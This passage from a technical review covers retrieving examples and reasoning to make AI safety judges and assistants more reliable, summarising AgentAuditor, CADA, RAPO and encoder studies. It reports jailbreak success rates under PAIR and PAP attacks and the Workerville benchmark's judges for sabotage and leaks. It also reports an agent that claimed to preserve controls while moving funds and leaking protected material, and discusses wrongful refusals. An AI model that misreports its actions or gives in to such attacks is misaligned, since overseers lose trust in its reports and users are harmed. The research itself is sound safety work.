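| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 11.2% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 69.3% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| ASDIV (arithmetic) | 75.8% | 70.8% | 84.4% |
| Bamboogle (factual) | 12.0% | 40.8% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA (factual) | 59.4% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

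Some of these gains may come from having two explanations per example instead of one. The comparison would be fairer if the other prompt had included a second correct explanation.

Chia and colleagues also compared five kinds of wrong explanation on GSM8K and Bamboogle. Average accuracy was 55.0% with correct explanations alone. Adding wrong explanations with shuffled numbers or names raised it to 66.6%, but adding ones with ordinary logical mistakes raised it only to 60.8%. This suggests that the model wasn't learning from the particular errors, because realistic errors should then have helped more than shuffled ones.

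Together, the two studies suggest that models learn a good deal from the form of the examples and somewhat less from their logic. The label also seems to matter, since bad reasoning lowered accuracy when presented as good and raised accuracy when presented as bad. But neither study tested safety or retrieved its examples, and both used models that are now very old.

Whether the reasons are correct may also matter more for safety than for arithmetic. A model that already knows how to add can ignore a faulty sum in an example, but it can't work out an operator's policy on its own. If the reason in the dog example said "refuse because the question involves a neighbour's pet", the model might apply that rule to the cat.

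### How AgentAuditor retrieves reasoning

The most detailed test of retrieved reasoning comes from *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Its system labels records of what agents have done as safe or unsafe. It neither changes how the agents behave nor writes safer replies.

AgentAuditor uses one language model throughout, plus an encoder that produces embeddings of 512 numbers. It works like this:

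1. The model reads each record in a dataset and describes three features: the scenario (such as online shopping), the type of risk, and what the agent did. It writes these in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list.
2. The encoder makes four embeddings for each record, one for the full content and one for each feature.
3. Software groups similar records into clusters, aiming for about a tenth as many clusters as records. It keeps the most typical record from each.
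4. The model receives each of these records with its correct label, and writes reasoning that leads to that label. The system stores the result.
5. For a new record, the system finds the eight stored records with the most similar content.
6. It re-ranks those eight by their features and keeps the top three.
7. It puts those three records and their reasoning in a prompt, and the model judges the new record.

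The re-ranking score for a stored record j is:

score(j) = w₁ × cos(scenario, scenarioⱼ) + w₂ × cos(risk, riskⱼ) + w₃ × cos(behaviour, behaviourⱼ)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ control how much each feature counts, and Luo and colleagues set them by experiment. To see what re-ranking does, imagine an agent that was told to free up disk space and deleted a customer's only backup without asking. The similarities below are invented, and each weight is one third:

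| Stored record | Content | Scenario | Risk | Behaviour | Re-ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent frees up disk space by deleting temporary files, after asking | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Agent tidying an inbox deletes legal correspondence without asking | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The first search ranks the other disk-space record highest because it shares so many words with the new record. Re-ranking puts the inbox record first because the agent made the same kind of mistake in it as in the new record. This only works if the inbox record was among the first eight and the model correctly described the risk in the new record, which is already a large part of judging that risk.

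An assistant that answers questions couldn't copy this method exactly, because it has to choose examples before it replies, when there is no behaviour to compare. It could re-rank by scenario and risk alone, or draft a hidden reply first and use that as the behaviour.

### How well AgentAuditor judges

Luo and colleagues tested ten models on R-Judge, an existing set of agent records, and on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 records that they built and labelled. Every model improved on every test. These are some of the accuracies:

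| Model | R-Judge: alone | R-Judge: with AgentAuditor | ASSEBench security: alone | ASSEBench security: with AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81.2% | 96.1% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% | 94.3% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 89.4% | 60.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 75.4% | 49.7% | 81.0% |

A single human annotator averaged 95.7% on R-Judge and 94.3% on the security records, so the best results are close to human accuracy. Luo and colleagues excluded the stored examples from the tests, but those examples came from the same datasets as the test records. Gains will probably be smaller for an operator whose new cases look less like the stored examples.

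Retrieval also didn't beat fine-tuning on a model of the same size. ShieldAgent, a judge that other researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 81.4% on R-Judge and 84.0% on the security records. Qwen 2.5 7B with AgentAuditor scored 75.3% and 78.2%. But an operator can use AgentAuditor with a much stronger model without training anything.

To find out which parts mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on R-Judge:

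| Version | Accuracy | Unsafe records caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Told to reason, no examples | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| Three retrieved examples, no reasoning | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Three random examples with reasoning | 82.8% | 92.7% |
| All stored examples with reasoning | 72.0% | 84.9% |
| Three retrieved examples with reasoning, no features | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Complete system | 96.1% | 96.3% |

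Relevant examples and written reasoning each did little alone, but together they raised accuracy by about 13 points, and adding the features raised it by another two. When the model reasoned without examples, it caught more unsafe records but also flagged more safe ones, and its accuracy fell. Giving it every stored example was worse still, which is strong evidence for selecting a few.

Some ASSEBench records are ambiguous, so Luo and colleagues labelled these twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Gemini's accuracy on its own was 68.0% by the strict standard and 82.6% by the lenient one. With AgentAuditor, it rose to 91.3% and 91.4%. Gemini seems to have learned whichever standard applied from the examples. An operator with its own policy likewise needs a collection of examples from which the model can learn that policy.

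*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later used the method in a benchmark that places agents in simulated workplaces. Three judges look for leaked information, destructive actions and work that the agent deliberately did badly. For each judgment, the system retrieves the three most similar past records, and this time human experts wrote the reasons as well as the labels. On 200 held-out records per judge, the judges agreed with human labels 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of the time. The researchers used those same records to choose the best of three underlying models, so the figures may be slightly too high. They report no comparison with judges that had no examples, so it is unknown how much retrieval helped.

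AgentAuditor shows that retrieved reasoning can help a model recognise unsafe behaviour. As with the filters described earlier, this result isn't evidence that the model would write better replies.

### Detailed rules or simple rules with cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of reasoning from cases while answering. They started from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before answering. They compared long, detailed rules to a short set of rules plus illustrative cases.

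Their first experiment used prompting alone. The model had to analyse the request, decide whether to comply, and then reply. They sent 313 harmful requests to three models, first as written and then disguised by two attacks. PAIR has another model rewrite the request repeatedly, while PAP rewords it persuasively. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Attack | No safety prompt | Detailed rules | Simple rules with cases |
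|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAP | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAP | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought 8B | None | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Deepthought 8B | PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Deepthought 8B | PAP | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

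Jin and colleagues emphasise that simple rules with cases beat detailed rules in every row, but for the Llama models the comparison with no safety prompt is more important. Under attack, asking these models to reason about safety usually made them much easier to fool. This may be because writing an analysis gives a model a chance to accept the attacker's cover story. Only Deepthought, which its developers built to reason before answering, became consistently safer.

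Jin and colleagues shortened the rules at the same time as they added cases, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the cases. The system also didn't search for the cases most similar to each request.

Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest, the set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Jin and colleagues suspect that the rules made the models give too much weight to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. In their case prompt, they also told the model to refuse in one sentence, though an assistant should offer the user another way to solve the problem.

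The rest of the results come from training. Jin and colleagues had each model write reasoning using the case prompt, then trained the model to produce similar reasoning without the prompt. Their full method, Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model loses a point for complying, gets no points for refusing without reasoning, and gains a point for refusing with reasoning.

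| Model and training | PAIR attacks that succeeded | PAP attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, copying case-based reasoning | 30.5% | 12.2% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought 8B, no extra training | 84.0% | 48.7% | 88.8% |
| Deepthought 8B, copying case-based reasoning | 78.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
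| Deepthought 8B, CADA | 76.2% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

CADA made both models safer without making them refuse more harmless requests, although PAIR attacks still succeeded against Deepthought three times out of four. Training Deepthought on bare refusals lowered PAIR's success rate much further, to 51.4%, but made the model considerably less helpful.

These are the study's best results, but they came from changing the models' weights, so they don't show that putting cases in a prompt works. The prompting results are more relevant to an operator who leaves the weights alone, and they are mixed. Anyone planning to add case-based reasoning to a prompt should first test it against disguised requests, because the Llama models looked fine until they faced such attacks.

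### Whether the reasoning shows what determined the answer

A sensible comparison followed by a sensible reply does not show that the comparison produced the reply. In an example from Jin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was given the case prompt and asked about assassination techniques. In its analysis, the model noted the danger, then wrote that the request might be educational and that it would therefore provide an informative response. It then refused. Jin and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but the refusal contradicts the analysis, so something else must have contributed to the refusal.

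The way reasoning is produced can also disconnect it from the decision. AgentAuditor's model is given the correct label before it writes the stored reasoning, so the reasoning is a justification for that label. CADA's reward checks only that some reasoning is present. Jin and colleagues report that any reasoning before a refusal was generally reasonable, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to base its reply on that reasoning.

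Agents can misdescribe their actions as well. In one Workerville run, an agent wrote that it was monitoring disclosure and preserving controls. Meanwhile, it transferred 600 units of funds to a temporary address and sent outsiders five emails containing protected material. The Workerville judges therefore base their decisions on the agent's recorded actions rather than its stated intentions.

Written reasoning can still improve answers even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached them, as AgentAuditor's results suggest. Reviewers can also check it for errors. If the comparison for the cat question claims that the user wants to poison the cat, for example, the operator has found a fault to fix.

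An operator can better test whether a stated reason matters by changing the fact it depends on. If the model's stated reason for declining is that the user wanted to make the dog sick, the operator can remove that phrase from the request and send it again. If the model still declines, the stated reason was at most part of why it declined the first time.

### Models already trained to reason

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt contains no example of it. Showing them how to reason step by step may add little, but they can still lack information about what an operator considers unsafe.

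AgentAuditor provides the best evidence on this. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, improved from 76.2% to 95.6% on R-Judge, and Qwen 2.5 32B, a model of the same size without that training, improved from 75.2% to 95.6%. In tests with parts of AgentAuditor removed, an instruction to reason lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which is also trained to reason, while relevant examples with reasoning raised it substantially. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task was judging, so newer models that write replies may behave differently.

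A further possibility is that examples could prompt a reasoning model to think about safety when a disguise would otherwise distract it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, offer a simplified mathematical account of why disguises work. They treat a request x as the average of one harmful idea, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

Suppose the model has a detector, w, that responds to the harmful idea and ignores the others. Its response to a request with k harmless ideas is then w·c₀ / (k + 1), so nine harmless ideas reduce the signal to a tenth of its strength. Wei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of reasoning steps about safety must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse.

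They also measured how much of the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, was about safety. On the simplest of three levels of attack, the share was 55.1% before a refusal and 27.2% before a harmful answer. On the most complex level, the shares fell to 24.8% and 6.4%, while the attacks' success rate rose from 9% to 58%. This is only a correlation. A model that is already likely to refuse will write more about safety, so the extra safety reasoning may be a result of the decision instead of its cause.

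Wei and colleagues respond by training models to reason more about safety when a request is more complex. Retrieved reasons might have some of the same effect by putting relevant safety judgments in the prompt before the model starts reasoning, but the study doesn't test this. Examples can also make reasoning models less accurate, so an operator should compare them with a short instruction before assuming they help. If they do help, each example may only need to include the feature that determines the reply and the reply itself, leaving the rest of the reasoning to the model.

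## When similar text calls for a different answer

Nearest-neighbour retrieval relies on the assumption that similar requests deserve similar replies. This is usually true, but some safety decisions depend on a single word or on facts that aren't in the request.

### Why embeddings mostly reflect the topic

Suppose a company runs an assistant for bookkeepers, and two people write to it:

- "I look after my employer's accounts. How do I move money between them so that the auditor can trace it?"
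- "I look after my employer's accounts. How do I move money between them so that the auditor can't trace it?"

The first person wants to manage the money honestly, and the second may well be planning to embezzle it. But both requests are about employers, accounts, money and auditors, so an encoder will probably give them very similar embeddings. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this kind of failure. Standard training rewards broad similarity of meaning over precise distinctions, and the encoder must compress the whole sentence into one list of numbers.

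Permission and consequences are even harder to judge, because they often aren't in the text. Whether a bookkeeper may sign cheques depends on the employer's rules. "Can I add water to bleach?" and "Can I add ammonia to bleach?" differ by one word, but it takes some knowledge of chemistry to recognize that the second mixture produces toxic gas.

### How a search picks the wrong examples

The table shows what might happen with two requests to the bookkeeping assistant. The similarities are invented.

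| New request | Stored request | Stored reply | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money so that the auditor can trace it | Hide transfers from the auditor | Refusal | 0.96 |
| Move money so that the auditor can trace it | Keep records of transfers between company accounts | Full answer | 0.83 |
| Add my own company to my employer's supplier list without my manager knowing | Add a new company to my employer's supplier list | Full answer | 0.94 |
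| Add my own company to my employer's supplier list without my manager knowing | Bill my employer for work that nobody did | Refusal | 0.79 |

If the system uses only the closest match, the honest bookkeeper's prompt contains a refusal, which the model may copy, and the dishonest bookkeeper's prompt contains step-by-step instructions.

Choosing examples by label doesn't prevent this, because a justified refusal and a good answer both count as safe examples. Adding an unsafe example could even hurt the honest bookkeeper. The closest unsafe example might be a reply that explained how to hide transfers. The safe example would then be a refusal and the unsafe one an answer, which would suggest to the model that answering was the mistake.

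None of the studies of retrieved examples measured how often similar text calls for a different answer. The nearest evidence comes from Hu and Hooi's system, which stores rules instead of examples and wrongly refused more requests as its memory filled.

In the logs, a wrongful refusal of this kind would have high similarity scores and other refusals among its retrieved examples. The operator can resend the request several times with the examples and several times without them. If the model refuses only with the examples, they are the likely cause. Wrongly answering a harmful request is harder to detect, because someone who gets help with embezzlement won't complain. The operator would have to review a sample of answered requests, starting with those whose close matches include a refusal.

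### A test with the word "not"

Mohr and colleagues tested whether an encoder could tell a correct definition from a negated one. They took definitions such as "is a warm-blooded vertebrate", inserted "not", and compared each version's embedding with the embedding of the defined term.

They scored the results with ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct definition scores higher than a randomly chosen negated one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct definitions have similarities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 to their terms, and three negated ones have 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. The correct definition scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the ROC-AUC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

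The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 0.470 before any extra training. This is close enough to 0.5 that it is safer to say the encoder could hardly tell definitions from their negated versions, though Mohr and colleagues describe it as giving higher similarity to the negated ones.

They then fine-tuned it on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and of terms with definitions, along with "hard negatives", which are near-misses that the encoder has to learn to keep apart:

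| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or negated definition (ROC-AUC) | 0.470 | 0.980 |
| Right definition among the top ten results | 55.2% | 65.4% |
| Right paraphrase among the top ten results | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Right paraphrase ranked first, for phrases like "electric car" | 35.6% | 19.4% |

The hard negatives were essential for handling negation. A version trained without them scored 0.528, while an otherwise identical version trained with them scored 0.984. But fine-tuning also made the encoder worse at finding paraphrases, which a safety search has to do when people word the same question differently.

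The score of 0.980 probably overstates how well the training would work elsewhere. Mohr and colleagues used the same rule to make the negated definitions for training and testing, although the test terms were new. They also trained each version only once and didn't test safety requests.

Encoders have more trouble with some kinds of opposites than others. When Mohr and colleagues swapped a key word for its antonym, changing "a sustained increase in prices" to "a sustained decrease in prices", the encoder scored 0.894 even before fine-tuning. It might therefore separate "so that the auditor can see it" from "so that I can conceal it" better than it separates "can trace" from "can't trace".

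### Tests on harmful and harmless text

XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, also contains harmful counterparts, which makes it useful for testing encoders. *Safe-Embed* (2024) pairs 200 of the 250 harmless questions with harmful ones from the set and the other 50 with harmful questions written for the study.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used these 250 pairs in *Steering Frozen LLMs* and report that an ordinary encoder often places the two questions in a pair close together. In their words, "semantic similarity does not imply safety similarity". To reduce this problem, they join each ordinary embedding to a second list of numbers taken from the internal activity of a small safety model. The combined list separated harmful questions from harmless ones better than the ordinary embedding alone.

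A more recent test looks at replies. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, asked whether a reply's similarity to the average embedding of known safe replies shows that it is safe. The main comparisons used requests that had received both safe and unsafe replies, so that topic alone couldn't give the answer away. People had labelled the replies in both datasets. These are the ROC-AUC scores, with ranges across four encoders:

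| What the score uses | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The request, without the reply | 0.522–0.548 | 0.500 |
| Length of the reply | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| Similarity to the average safe reply | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 |
| Difference between the average safe and unsafe replies | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 |
| A simple classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 |

Similarity to safe replies was close to useless for telling safe replies from unsafe ones, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the length of the reply worked better. To see how this can happen, suppose the average safe embedding is (0.6, 0.2) and the average unsafe one is (0.8, −0.1). The dot product with the safe average is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 for a typical safe reply and 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46 for a typical unsafe one, so the unsafe reply scores as more similar to the safe average than the safe reply does.

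Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one corrects the order. The difference is (−0.2, 0.3), which gives scores of −0.06 for the safe reply and −0.19 for the unsafe one. In general, the gap between the two scores equals the squared length of the difference, so it is never negative. This guarantees the right order only on average, so individual replies can still be ranked wrongly.

In the real data, the two averages pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.947 to 0.999. About 100 to 630 labelled unsafe replies, depending on the dataset, were enough to get most of the benefit of subtraction. That is a reason to keep unsafe replies even if they are never shown to the model.

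The improved score is still too weak to use as a filter. Kadadekar set a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe replies. That threshold accepted only 15.3% to 26.3% of safe replies on PKU-SafeRLHF and at most 9.5% on BeaverTails.

Topic can also make an encoder look better than it is. Some topics attract more unsafe replies than others, and across each full dataset, the request alone predicted whether the reply was safe with scores of 0.679 to 0.831. An operator who tests an encoder on a mix of recipes and bomb-making requests could therefore get a high score even if the encoder is poor at distinguishing similar texts that call for different answers.

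*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports better results. Its classifier, trained on prompt embeddings, wrongly flagged only 5.4% of harmless prompts. The two findings are compatible because a trained classifier can learn which numbers in an embedding matter for safety, while cosine similarity weights them all equally. Kadadekar's trained classifier also did better than any similarity score.

The difficulty extends beyond encoders. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tried to detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. Detection was worse when the harmless prompts came from a set with many borderline requests than when they came from routine conversations.

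### When the text is identical

Better training can help an encoder separate "can trace" from "can't trace", but no encoder can separate two requests with exactly the same words. If f is the encoder and x₁ and x₂ are the same text, then f(x₁) = f(x₂). Both requests therefore have the same similarity to every stored entry e:

cos(f(x₁), e) = cos(f(x₂), e)

Both replies in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair answer the same request, so a search that uses only the request returns the same examples for both. Every comparison within a pair was therefore a tie, which is why the request alone scored exactly 0.500.

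A parent with a toddler and someone who wants to hurt a neighbour could both ask, "Which cleaning products make poison gas?" Retrieving similar examples can't show which of them is asking, and a larger language model couldn't tell from that sentence alone either. The operator therefore has to choose one policy for everyone who sends it. If 995 of 1,000 people are worried about safety and five mean harm, refusing everyone withholds a useful warning from the 995. Listing the products to keep apart and explaining what to do after exposure would probably serve them well, while telling the other five little that isn't on the label. Refusing everyone might be right for a request where the answer could help even one person kill many others.

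Reviewers should judge a stored reply as an answer to everyone who might send that text, not just the person who did. To give those people different answers, the system needs more context, such as earlier messages, the purpose of the product, or a role that the operator has verified. A user's unverified claim to a role is weaker evidence, because anyone can type "I'm the finance director".

### Gaps in the collection

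A search can also fail because the collection has nothing suitable. If bookkeepers start asking about cryptocurrency and no entry covers it, the best scores in the logs would be unusually low and the retrieved examples would be unrelated. If the system has a minimum score, the operator would instead see a run of requests with no examples. Reviewers can group these requests by topic to see which entries to write next.

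A gap is harder to notice when the collection has only refusals for a topic, because the scores would look excellent. An operator can find these gaps by counting the helpful replies and refusals stored for each topic.

### Conversations with the risk in an earlier turn

Suppose a user tells the bookkeeping assistant, "My boss never checks anything under £500," and a few messages later asks, "How do I split a payment into several smaller ones?" The second message is an ordinary accounting question, so the system will retrieve ordinary answers.

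Zhang and colleagues discuss attackers who deliberately change the context over several messages before making the real request. They recommend basing each decision on the state of the whole conversation, for example by carrying forward a short summary or a running measure of risk. With a running measure, a warning sign in the first message could still count when the fifth arrives, but one bad joke could also make the assistant too cautious for the rest of the conversation.

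Embedding the whole conversation may not work, because encoders have length limits. Two of the encoders in Kadadekar's study read at most 256 and 384 tokens. Software often cuts off any text past the limit, which in a long conversation could include the newest message.

The logs for a single message would show nothing wrong, with high scores, relevant examples and a helpful reply. The operator has to read the whole conversation, so the logs should link its messages. They should also record the exact text the system used for the search, which shows whether the encoder received the warning.

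### Languages the encoder handles poorly

An encoder trained mostly on English may place a Bengali question about bleach far from the English entry that answers it. It might also group texts by language, so that the system retrieves an unrelated Bengali entry. Kadadekar tested only English replies, so the results may not hold for other languages.

An operator who breaks the logs down by language might find that one language has lower scores, more requests without examples, or the same few entries appearing repeatedly. To check directly, the operator could have people translate a few hundred stored requests and count how many of the translations retrieve their originals. If the results are poor, the operator could use a multilingual encoder, add entries in that language, or translate requests before the search. Translation adds delay and can change a request's meaning, for example by weakening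 a threat or dropping a "not".

### Training the encoder on look-alikes

Mohr and colleagues' results suggest that an operator could fine-tune an encoder on pairs such as the two auditor requests to teach it to keep them apart. The training data should also include paraphrases that belong together, and the operator should check that the search still finds them.

Data from the operator's own field may help much more than general data. In another of their tests, the encoder had to match everyday questions with the short technical labels in a database. It put the right label in its top ten results 60.8% of the time without fine-tuning, 64.9% after training on dictionary data, and 84.5% after only 300 training steps on similar questions.

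Most of the work is writing and checking the pairs. After training, the operator also has to embed the whole collection again and set a new minimum score. Adding safety features, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids retraining the encoder but requires running a second model on every request.

### Searching on a summary of purpose

The system could also search with a description of what the user is trying to do. The best evidence for searching on something other than the original wording comes from reasoning problems, where matching on similar text can also retrieve poor examples.

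In *GraphIC*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in which Marissa hikes a 12-mile trail, walking four miles in the first hour and two in the second. A model had to work out how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour. A text search found other problems about hiking and running, and with those in its prompt, the model wrongly concluded that she had no distance left to walk. Their method found problems about stuffing envelopes and pricing toys, which also involve working out what remains and dividing it. With those examples, the model correctly answered 6 miles per hour.

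They tested two models on mathematics, programming and logic, with eight examples in each prompt. These are the average scores:

| How the system chose examples | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.54 | 66.46 |
| BM25 | 75.69 | 66.08 |
| Similar text, using BERT embeddings | 74.85 | 64.77 |
| Similar descriptions of the skills needed | 75.50 | 65.69 |
| GraphIC | 78.26 | 70.83 |

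Choosing examples by text similarity did slightly worse than choosing them at random for both models. However, BERT is an old encoder that wasn't trained to compare sentences, and the examples it picked did beat random ones on programming.

GraphIC has a language model draft a solution to the new question, then converts the draft into a graph of steps, such as "subtract, then divide". It looks for stored examples whose steps follow a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues report that even drafts with mistakes can be useful for this search.

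Removing irrelevant wording produced much of the benefit on some tasks. When the system embedded a bare list of the steps instead of the question, Llama's score rose from 74.15 to 78.31 on one set of mathematics problems and from 73.75 to 82.50 on logic, but barely changed on the other two tasks. A summary isn't always better, since searching on a description of the skills needed was no better on average than random choice.

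For the bookkeepers, the two summaries might be "wants to keep transfers visible to the auditor" and "wants to conceal transfers from the auditor". Asking the model to use opposites such as "visible" and "conceal", instead of "not visible", might help because the untrained encoder handled "not" poorly. The operator would have to summarise every stored request in the same way.

Writing a summary before each search adds at least one model call, and the summary can be wrong. If the model infers motives, it might describe an honest question as an attempt to deceive an auditor, and the search would then retrieve the refusals that the operator was trying to avoid. AgentAuditor limits this risk by searching on the full content first and using its descriptions only to re-rank the results.

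### Having a model reject irrelevant neighbours

A language model could instead check the results of an ordinary search. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a system that finds the stored examples of user intent most similar to a request and gives them to a language model, which decides the request's intent. If the model identifies a risk of self-harm, for instance, the system adds an instruction for handling it.

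For safety examples, the checking model could check whether the new request shares the feature that decided each stored case. It would reject the stored refusal to help hide transfers, because the honest bookkeeper wants the auditor to trace the money.

Models that read the full text can handle many look-alikes, but not all. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that one guard model, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, wrongly flagged 4.80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for another model and gives "How can I not bomb the test at school?" as an example of this kind of prompt. Researchers trained both models for this task, so a general-purpose model checking neighbours might do better or worse.

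The check adds a model call to every request. The search should return perhaps ten or twenty candidates so that the model has enough to choose from. If the model rejects them all, the system can use its usual fallback. Logging the rejections can help find gaps in the collection, because a topic where the model rejects nearly every candidate is probably poorly covered.

### Showing both look-alikes

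The operator can also link each refused request to a similar one that should be answered. When the search finds either one, the system puts both in the prompt, with a sentence explaining the difference. The prompts for both bookkeepers would then include the same two examples, a refusal to hide transfers and an explanation of how to document them. The model has to decide which example fits each request.

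Retrieving the linked safe and unsafe examples together makes the encoder's weakness less harmful, because it no longer matters which of the two ranks first. This needs no extra model call, but someone has to write the missing half of each pair, and the prompt gets longer. It also relies on the model to read the new request carefully. MEMBRANE stores conditions for blocking and allowing in a similar way, but uses them as a filter. Nobody has shown that linked examples improve a model's replies.

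### Asking the user

When a request is ambiguous, the assistant can ask for the missing context. One of the standing instructions that Zhang and colleagues' system can select is to ask a clarifying question before refusing if a harmless purpose is plausible.

The system should ask a question whose answer would change its reply. "Why do you want to know?" sounds accusing and is likely to get a vague response. Asking "Is this for the firm's own records, or has someone asked you to keep it from the auditor?" would help both an employee doing routine work and one whose manager is pressuring them. The system should then search again with the user's answer included, or it will retrieve the same examples.

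Questioning everyone who mentions an auditor would take up users' time and quickly become annoying. Users can also lie. The assistant should therefore ask only when either answer would be safe to act on, even if false. If a false answer could lead to serious harm, the operator needs verified context or a reply that is safe to give to anyone.

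## When the examples make the answer worse

Suppose someone writes to the household assistant, "I've just cleaned the sink with bleach, but there's still limescale. What will shift it?" The search returns an example labeled safe, in which the assistant recommended vinegar for limescale in a kettle. The label is correct, but if the model copies that advice, the vinegar could react with bleach left in the sink and release chlorine gas.

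Relevant examples can also weaken the operator's other instructions, and a model may copy an unsafe reply that it was supposed to avoid.

### Copying the unsafe reply

In the earlier Bayesian illustration, a model that ignored the label on an unsafe example lost everything it had gained from the safe one.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, studied a simpler version of this problem. The title refers to the idea that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The researchers gave models a system prompt that banned one topic and offered another, such as a chatbot that may discuss British universities but not American ones. The test conversations tended to lead towards the banned topic, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's next reply mentioned it:

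| Model | Mentions with no instruction | Mentions when told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B, after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after extra training | 34% | 15% |

Castricato and colleagues write that naming a topic makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the instruction is to avoid it. Their results show this for only one model, whose mentions rose by 3 points with a stated margin of 1.3. It's fairer to say that some models ignored the instruction and others partly followed it. Extra training on pairs of replies, one that mentioned a banned topic and a revision that didn't, roughly halved mentions of topics that weren't in the training data, so models seem able to learn to follow such instructions.

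These models are old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better. But the study tested only an instruction that names a topic, whereas an unsafe example contains a whole reply, which gives the model more to copy.

There is little direct evidence about labelled unsafe examples. ATHENA's agent did as well with one unsafe example as with one safe example, but in only about 30 tests. But GPT-3 seems to have partly copied the long answers that Gao and Das labelled as bad.

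Bad examples might also affect answers on other subjects. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure computer code, can start behaving badly on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To look for a pattern in where this happens, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then scored the models' answers to 822 ordinary prompts for "evilness".

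Answers were worse on prompts closer to the training data, with distance measured from the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. Changing the data's format but not its content, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

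This could be a problem for retrieval, which picks the unsafe examples closest to the request. But the results come from training, and examples in a prompt may not follow the same pattern. When Li and colleagues used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, they found no relationship between distance and evilness.

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin and others, 2026) addresses prompts more directly. Its bad examples, unlike contrastive pairs, have no labels, so a series of them encourages the model to give another bad answer. Harm from these examples therefore doesn't show that labelled pairs would cause the same harm.

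Software that shortens a long example must keep its label. If the label comes after the reply and the software cuts off the end, the model gets the bad advice without the warning.

### Safe examples that weaken the system prompt

Even safe examples can make a model less safe. This often happened when Wang and colleagues used only safe examples in a study comparing system prompts that give the model a role with ones that set it a task.

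They added three examples to each system prompt. The examples were either ordinary questions with correct answers, such as one about the capital of France, or harmful requests with refusals. They then sent the models harmful requests from AdvBench, disguised with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the share of safe replies with each system prompt alone, followed by the change in percentage points after adding examples:

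| Model | Role prompt alone | Ordinary examples | Refusals | Task prompt alone | Ordinary examples | Refusals |
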